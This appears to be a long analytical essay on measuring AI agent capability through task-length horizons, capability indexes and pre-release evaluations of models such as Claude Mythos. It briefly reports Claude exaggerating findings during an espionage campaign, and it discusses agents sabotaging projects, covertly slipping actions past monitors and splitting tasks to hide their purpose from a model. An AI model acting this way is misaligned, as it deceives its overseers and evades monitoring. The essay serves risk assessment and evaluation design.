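Another reply is that some of the tasks researchers delegate are impossible. The idea may not work, or the agent may lack a file or permission it needs. If a fifth of OpenAI's tasks at every length were impossible, the October success rates on the remaining tasks would be 57.5% and 44%, and the 80% horizon would be about 44 minutes instead of 16.

Impossible tasks probably don't explain the whole gap. Multiplying Naam's 12 minutes by 33 gives a benchmark horizon of about 6.6 hours for OpenAI's own models, so they should complete roughly 80% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, but they completed 35%. Impossible tasks would have to make up about 56% of the tasks researchers delegated at that length to explain the difference. A fairer test would measure how often OpenAI's researchers finish the same tasks themselves. Even METR's paid professionals failed about half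 of their attempts at its longer tasks.

Task selection could raise or lower the internal figures. Researchers may delegate mainly the work they expect an agent to do well, which would make the agents look better than they are. In interviews for a separate study, some developers told METR (2026) that they attempted different types of tasks when they had agents, choosing ones that suited AI's strengths. But a researcher with plenty of cheap agents can also give them tasks they will probably fail, since little is lost if they do. As agents improve, people may give them harder work of the same nominal length, which would hide some of the improvement. OpenAI's task mix did change between March and October, so neither the 46% nor the rise from 23% measures ability alone.

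The difference in human times and the impossible tasks could together account for most of the 33-fold gap, although nobody has measured either effect at OpenAI. Naam has a stronger case against using a converted benchmark horizon to plan ordinary work. A manager who reads "26.7 hours at 80%" and delegates day-long jobs would expect the agent to finish four out of five. OpenAI's experience with much shorter jobs doesn't support that expectation.

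### Experiments with fixed tasks

A controlled experiment, unlike company records, can separate the effect of better agents from that of better decisions about what to delegate. But people who are used to AI may refuse to work without it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more and more developers chose not to take part in a METR study that began in August 2025 because they did not want to give up AI. The researchers believe that this made their estimate of the speed-up too low. They also distrusted the recorded working times of developers who ran several agents at once.

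In a newer pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), all participants used AI to try to shorten the running time of the same script for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and allowed eight hours of active human time. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

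Everyone in the pilot did the same task, so users of the better model could not have picked easier work. The pilot also measured active human time, so it shows how much less time people needed to spend with the newer model to reach a given result, which a horizon test cannot show. But the 1.8 ratio compares two AI models, so it does not measure how much AI helps compared with working without it, and it might differ at another level of performance. One optimisation task is also a narrow basis for conclusions about research in general, especially as Opus 4.6 was unusually good at this kind of work in METR's earlier tests.

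In *Requesting Expert Reasoning*, Wang, He and Lu (2026) controlled when an agent could ask for help. The agent had to complete Minecraft tasks, such as making a stone pickaxe, in newly generated worlds. It divided each task into subtasks and counted a subtask as failed if it took too many steps. After a failure, the agent tried to correct itself. After more than a set number of failures in a row, it asked a human expert.

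The set number controls how autonomous the agent is. With a low value, the agent asks for help often, and with an infinite value, it never asks. Wang and colleagues tested different values and chose three, which they judged the best balance between success and the burden on the expert. With that setting, help increased success rates by 32% on tasks of normal difficulty and by nearly 70% on very difficult ones.

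Some of that gain may have come from the system's other software rather than the expert's knowledge. Wang and colleagues had trained a second language model to question a source of information and turn the answers into a plan. The system also had a ready-made movement for escaping from places with no useful resources, such as a desert without trees.

Brief help also works unusually well in Minecraft because the agent often fails for lack of one fact, which a person can supply in a sentence. For example, it may not know that the best way to find stone is to dig downwards. OpenAI's researchers complained about their agents' research judgement, which is harder to correct with a hint.

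### What an intervention log should record

An assisted horizon would be the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time with a stated amount of human help. Evaluators can compare two such figures only if they know what the helpers did and how much time and effort it took.

Evaluators have to write part of the record before the run starts. This part should contain the exact instructions, how the task was chosen, the estimated task length, whether that estimate assumes a newcomer or an expert on the project, and the rules for helping the agent. Otherwise an evaluator might step in only on runs that look promising, or revise the estimated length after seeing how the agent did.

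For each intervention, the log should record the kind of help, the exact words or edits, how much of the task the agent had completed, whether the agent asked for help, and whether the helper had seen a solution. An entry for the conversion task might read: "Script written but untested. Colleague, who has not seen the answer, notices wrong dates without being asked. Four minutes reading, one minute writing. Hint: the dates are in American order." If the log recorded only the message, the help would seem to have taken one minute instead of five.

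The log should include checks that find nothing for the same reason. In the hourly-check example, the person spends time on every check, even when the agent continues unchanged. The log should also include approvals and every parallel attempt that someone discarded. If a person did part of the work, the log should state how long that part would normally take, so that the evaluator does not credit the agent with the full task.

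The most useful addition would be to save the agent's working state just before each intervention. The evaluator could then run several copies from that point with the help and several without it. If eight of ten assisted copies finished the job and three of ten unaided ones did, the help would have raised the estimated chance of success from 30% to 80%. The unaided copies would also show how often the agent recovers by itself, which OpenAI's count of interventions doesn't measure.

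## Pre-deployment tests: which figures inform judgements of risk

Evaluators judging a model before its release seldom have time to vary the token budget, the scaffold and the amount of human help. A standard horizon measurement takes at least one to two weeks, because METR launches about a thousand runs, repairs tasks that break and has several people review suspicious results. Anthropic gave METR ten business days with each of two models it released in September 2026. METR therefore judged the company's Claude Mythos models, which are among its most capable, on smaller and more varied evidence. The main question was whether a model could take over AI research and development (AI R&D), which might speed up AI progress sharply while leaving few people to oversee it.

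### Why 38 hard tasks set no upper limit

In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly set an upper limit on what the model could do. Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview, and it solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved. METR concluded that these tasks could not provide an upper limit and that it would have to build more hard ones.

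Only failures can set an upper limit on what a model can do. Suppose a model had failed all 38 tasks, with one attempt at each. A model with a true success rate of 7.6% on tasks of this kind would do that only about 5% of the time (0.924^38 ≈ 0.05), so an evaluator could be fairly confident that the true rate was below about 8%. A model that solves most of the tasks can do work this hard, but it might also be able to do work ten times as long, so its results set only a lower limit.

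A fitted horizon may not show the limit of a model's ability. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives the 95% interval for the early version of Mythos Preview as 8.5 to 55 hours. The suite's maximum is 30 hours, so the upper end comes from the assumed shape of the curve, not from failures on 55-hour tasks. If a model solved every task in the suite, its results would fit a horizon of 100 hours about as well as one of 1,000. Even observed failures are evidence of a limit only if a larger token budget or a better scaffold would not have prevented them.

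METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to "fully and reliably automate R&D for frontier projects spanning multiple weeks", partly because of the kinds of mistakes it made. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritised the wrong information. METR also considered the trend in earlier models and limited information from Anthropic, both of which suggested an ordinary step forward. It said that a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from the developer.

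### Mythos 5.1 and 5.2: more evidence from inside the company

For the next model, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on what Anthropic told it. The company supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview a member of its AI R&D Intel team. METR also used a source it could not disclose, which made it more confident about the upper limit of the model's abilities.

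METR added three tests of its own. In Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of a public competition, an agent tries to speed up the training of a small language model. In Sunlight, an agent carries out open-ended research and writes a report. Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) tests reasoning about abstract arguments that people have rated.

Mythos 5.1 did much better on the speedrun than Anthropic's public models, although METR thought Anthropic might have trained its models specifically for similar tasks. The model performed below expert level on Sunlight and LMCA, the tests that demand the most judgement. The researcher METR interviewed had the same impression of its weaknesses. METR reached the same conclusion about multi-week projects as it had in June.

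These results are evidence that the model's judgement was weaker than its engineering. METR also had to argue that judgement matters for AI R&D. In findings that Anthropic included in the model's system card, a technical report published with a release, METR reasons that much real research gives feedback less often than tests do, and that this feedback takes more resources to get. A researcher has to predict which experiment is worth running and often has to invent a way to tell whether it worked. METR called this view tentative. If most AI R&D instead resembles the speedrun, Mythos 5.1 was closer to automating it than METR supposed.

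METR expected Mythos 5.1 to speed up researchers noticeably. Anthropic's technical staff had estimated that the earlier Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, while the company estimated that it sped up its overall progress by less than a factor of two. METR suspected the staff's figure was too high.

Anthropic did not run many of its automated R&D tasks on Mythos 5.1 because recent models had already passed the best human scores on them. It put more weight on CoBench, which gives a model the company's code, logs and messages as they were at some past date and tests whether it can find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that. It also scored slightly below Claude Opus 5, although Anthropic's staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind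 of work. Mythos 5.1 may have scored lower because it tended to run shorter investigations with the same token budget.

Later in September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 with five tasks. It asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI R&D at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. The second question concerns the company's rate of progress, which testing a model on tasks cannot measure.

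METR recorded its observations on Mythos 5.2 on 23 September and published them in November. METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above the public model Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, based mainly on the speedrun and information from Anthropic. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI R&D, but was uncertain about this. As in the two September assessments, METR wrote the first draft, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it.

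By the time that summary appeared, METR had published a broader study based on much more internal information. The study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. In September, Anthropic had reported no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI, but warned that its indicators lagged.

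The internal evidence is more direct evidence of acceleration than any horizon, but outsiders can check less of it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR also found that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a reader with all of it might still disagree with METR's estimate.

### METR's November update

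METR also needed tasks that new models could fail. In their November update, Kinniment and colleagues added a set of much longer tasks called TH2 and estimated that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the original doubling time of seven months. Two doublings, from a working week to roughly a working month, would take about seven months instead of fourteen.

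The update also introduced a capability index, a measure of the same kind as the ECI that Naam converted into horizons. The ECI comes from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, set out to compare models that no single benchmark can separate. A weak model and a much weaker one both score zero on a hard test, and two strong models may both score nearly 100% on an easy one. If enough models take overlapping sets of tests, a statistical model can place them all on one scale:

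expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how quickly scores rise with capability. METR's horizon curve has the same form, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of C and the logarithm of task length in place of D. An index, however, estimates difficulty from the models' own scores, so nobody has to time a person on a month-long task. But its units are arbitrary. Anthropic's version of the ECI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and puts Mythos 5.1 at about 162, and that 32-point gap does not correspond to any particular amount of work.

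An index can also be too coarse to separate successive models. Anthropic's scores for Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are 159.5, 160.7 and 162.0, with 95% intervals about nine to eleven points wide. These intervals probably overstate the uncertainty about how the models rank, because an unusual mix of benchmarks would tend to shift all three scores together. Even so, a difference of one or two points is weak evidence that one model is more dangerous than another.

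The new judgement tasks gave less impressive results than the software tasks. Newsroom America, summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Models are improving at this work, however. METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Two verbal ratings are not enough to calculate a growth rate, and Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The 3.6-month doubling time is therefore little help in predicting when a model's research judgement will match an expert's.

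### What a failed attempt costs

A model that cannot take over a research programme could still be dangerous in other ways, and the number of attempts that matters depends on the threat. Someone looking for a flaw in a copy of a program on their own computer can fail a thousand times without alerting anyone, and can check whether an exploit works by running it. The best guide to this threat is pass@k with a large token budget. An AI agent that tried to sabotage a project inside a company with good monitoring might be caught and shut down after one mistake, so its reliability in a single attempt matters much more.

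Many threats lie in between. Suppose each try succeeds with probability s, and each failure ends the whole effort with probability d, perhaps because a defender notices. Let P be the chance of eventual success. Either the first try succeeds, or it fails without ending the effort and the attacker is back where they started:

P = s + (1 − s)(1 − d)P

Solving for P gives

P = s / (s + (1 − s)d)

This assumes that s and d stay the same from one try to the next, that tries are independent and that the attacker never runs out of time or money. The middle column of the table shows the result when every target gives the attacker a 5% chance per try. In the last column, half the targets are impossible and the other half give a 10% chance, so the average is still 5%.

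| Chance that a failure ends the effort | Eventual success, all targets equally hard | Eventual success, half the targets impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 5% | 51% | 34% |
| 20% | 21% | 18% |
| 50% | 10% | 9% |
| 100% | 5% | 5% |

An agent that succeeds on one try in twenty looks harmless, but if it can retry, it eventually succeeds about half the time when only 5% of its failures end the effort, and about 10% of the time when half of them do. The average effort lasts about ten tries in the first case and about two in the second. Variation between tasks matters most when failures rarely end the effort, because the attacker then makes enough tries to waste many of them on an impossible target.

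The equation can also be used to calculate growth in the horizon. The eventual odds of success equal the odds on one try divided by d, so on METR's logistic curve the 50% horizon grows by a factor of d^(−1/β). METR found that, when all models share one slope, a β of about 0.84 predicts best. At that slope, a d of 5% multiplies the horizon by 35 and a d of 50% multiplies it by 2.3. The factor of 35 is far too high for real agents because, like the twelvefold gain calculated for six attempts by GPT-5, it assumes that all tasks of the same length are equally hard.

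Independence can also fail in other ways. A defender who has seen one attack may watch more closely, which raises d and lowers s. An attacker who learns from failures can raise s. To use the formula, an evaluator would need to measure d and s over a series of attempts on a defended system, but most capability tests record only whether the agent succeeded.

Some threats require many successes in a row. If a covert agent has a 99% chance of getting each suspicious action past a monitor and needs a hundred such actions, its chance of escaping notice throughout is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A 50% or even an 80% horizon on software tasks gives almost no information about that probability. METR has published early work on a more direct test, which measures how well monitors catch agents doing side tasks and how well agents evade the monitors.

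Biological weapons are a different case because a failed experiment can waste weeks and may not reveal what went wrong. Anthropic's automated biology tests showed modest gains for Mythos 5.1. Experts who probed the model for Anthropic found that it gave overoptimistic plans, missed how errors compound over a programme with many steps, and rarely produced ideas they considered new. An attacker cannot easily make up for these weaknesses with more attempts, since each attempt is expensive and its results are slow to check. Anthropic considers automated tests necessary but not sufficient for judging this risk.

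### A spying campaign with occasional human direction

Attackers can also use people to make up for an agent's weaknesses. In November 2025, Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about thirty organisations. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A small number of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decision points in each operation.

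The human operators' decisions included whether to move from scouting a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords and what data to take. They also had to check the results, because Claude sometimes exaggerated what it had found or reported passwords that did not work. The operators were therefore catching errors and choosing what to do next, which are two of the things that help research agents most.

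When the campaign took place, the longest horizon METR had published was GPT-5's, at 2 hours 17 minutes. A forecaster who treated that as the limit on what an attacker could do with AI would have underestimated the threat, because the attackers divided their work into smaller tasks and never needed one agent to complete a whole operation alone. Dividing the work also helped them hide its purpose from the model.

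If people did 10 to 20% of the labour, a team of the same size could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. The real gain could be smaller, because Anthropic's percentages are rough and do not measure hours, and the remaining human work may be the slowest part. But a threat estimate should start from what the attacker's people and AI can do together. METR's judgement that a model probably cannot automate a research project unaided is not an upper bound on what a skilled group could do with it.

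### Forecasts that later models have tested

Risk assessments also need forecasts, since a company may take months to put safeguards in place. A statistic used for forecasting should remain stable when analysts change their methods, and it should predict new results. Most published evidence concerns stability.

The growth rate of the 50% horizon meets the first standard much better than the horizon itself does. In the reanalysis by ErnestScribbler, one plausible systematic error in the human times shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but hardly changed the doubling time. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR's stronger workers did the harder tasks, a bias this check could not test.

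The 80% horizon adds little to a forecast. If all models share one slope, it reaches any given length 2.4 doublings after the 50% horizon does, which is about nine months at the latest growth rate and about seventeen months at the original one. These delays are less reliable if the slope differs between models.

A stable trend can still predict badly if growth speeds up. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. From that starting point, a seven-month doubling time predicts 13 to 16 hours for models released ten to twelve months later, and a four-month doubling time predicts 27 to 39 hours. Faisal's account of METR's November update puts recent models at about a working week, or 40 hours. The faster trend came much closer, but this is a weak test because it relies on one starting point, with an interval from under two hours to over twenty, and METR had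 changed its tasks in the meantime.

Two forecasters published numbers before the results were known, which makes the comparison fairer. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted that the leading 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and that she raised her estimate because recent growth might be faster. By early March she thought the forecast was much too low, because METR had put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours.

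The other forecast, in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026), used a capability index. Donahue fitted a line relating overall benchmark ability to METR's horizons for 14 reasoning models and, in April, predicted a horizon of 16 hours for Claude Mythos, a month before METR published its estimate.

| Forecast | Basis | Predicted 50% horizon | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, January 2026 | Trend in horizons, adjusted upwards | 24 h by the end of 2026 (15 to 40 h between her 20th and 80th percentiles) | About a working week by November |
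| Donahue, April 2026 | Benchmark scores converted to horizons | 16 h for Claude Mythos | At least 16 h for an early version (8.5 to 55 h) |

Donahue's prediction looks better than Cotra's, but it was easier to make. He already had Mythos's benchmark scores and had to predict only its result on METR's test, whereas Cotra had to predict models that did not yet exist. Any forecast between 9 and 55 hours would have fallen within METR's interval. Donahue's line fitted the earlier models closely (R² = 0.977, where 1 is a perfect fit), but benchmark scores and horizons both rise over time, so we would expect a close fit even if scores are a poor guide to a particular model's horizon.

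An index can estimate a new model's horizon before anyone has run METR's tasks, which is useful during a two-week assessment, but forecasters still have to extend a trend to predict next year's models. So far, the recent growth rate of the 50% horizon seems to have given better predictions than its long-run average, though that is a judgement from a few cases in a single year.

Trends measured at a fixed token budget have been tested less as forecasts. AISI found that cyber horizons grow faster at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. This is a good reason to expect a low budget to understate progress, but the finding comes from a small number of models that AISI had already tested. To show that the high-budget trend forecasts better, AISI would have to predict later models' horizons at both budgets and compare the errors.

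A single index also hides differences between fields. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports an overall ECI of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 leads on software benchmarks, 167 to 164. An evaluator worried about automated AI R&D would probably care more about the software scores, and an evaluator worried about a different risk might not need either set of scores.

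The same caution applies to growth rates. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have focused on these fields, where automatic checking makes it easy to train models. Epoch AI found no acceleration on a fourth measure, WeirdML V2, but could easily have missed one because it had only about a year of older data for that measure.

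### Equal index scores and unequal work

Epoch AI has also compared its index with real work. Its staff gave models tasks from their own regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to people. In the October 2026 round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met about 65% of the grading criteria on average.

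A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the ECI. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although their ECI scores were roughly equal. None of the six met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

Fable 5.2 could average 82% and still complete far fewer than 82% of the tasks. If a task has ten requirements and a model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each, it will meet all ten only 14% of the time. METR found a similar gap in its follow-up work on software, where agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it.

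The 17-point gap is some of the most direct evidence that a general index can miss differences that matter at work. It comes from one organisation and a small collection of tasks, so it cannot establish how often that happens. It also doesn't show that METR's horizon would have predicted the gap. The closest evidence on that question is internal data from OpenAI and Google, where agents performed well below the level implied by converted benchmark scores. However, the companies' tasks and human times differed from METR's.

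Epoch's graders saw some of the same weaknesses that METR had found in the Mythos models. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. A model with that bias selects poorly, so letting it write ten reports and submit its favourite may add little, even if one of the ten is good.
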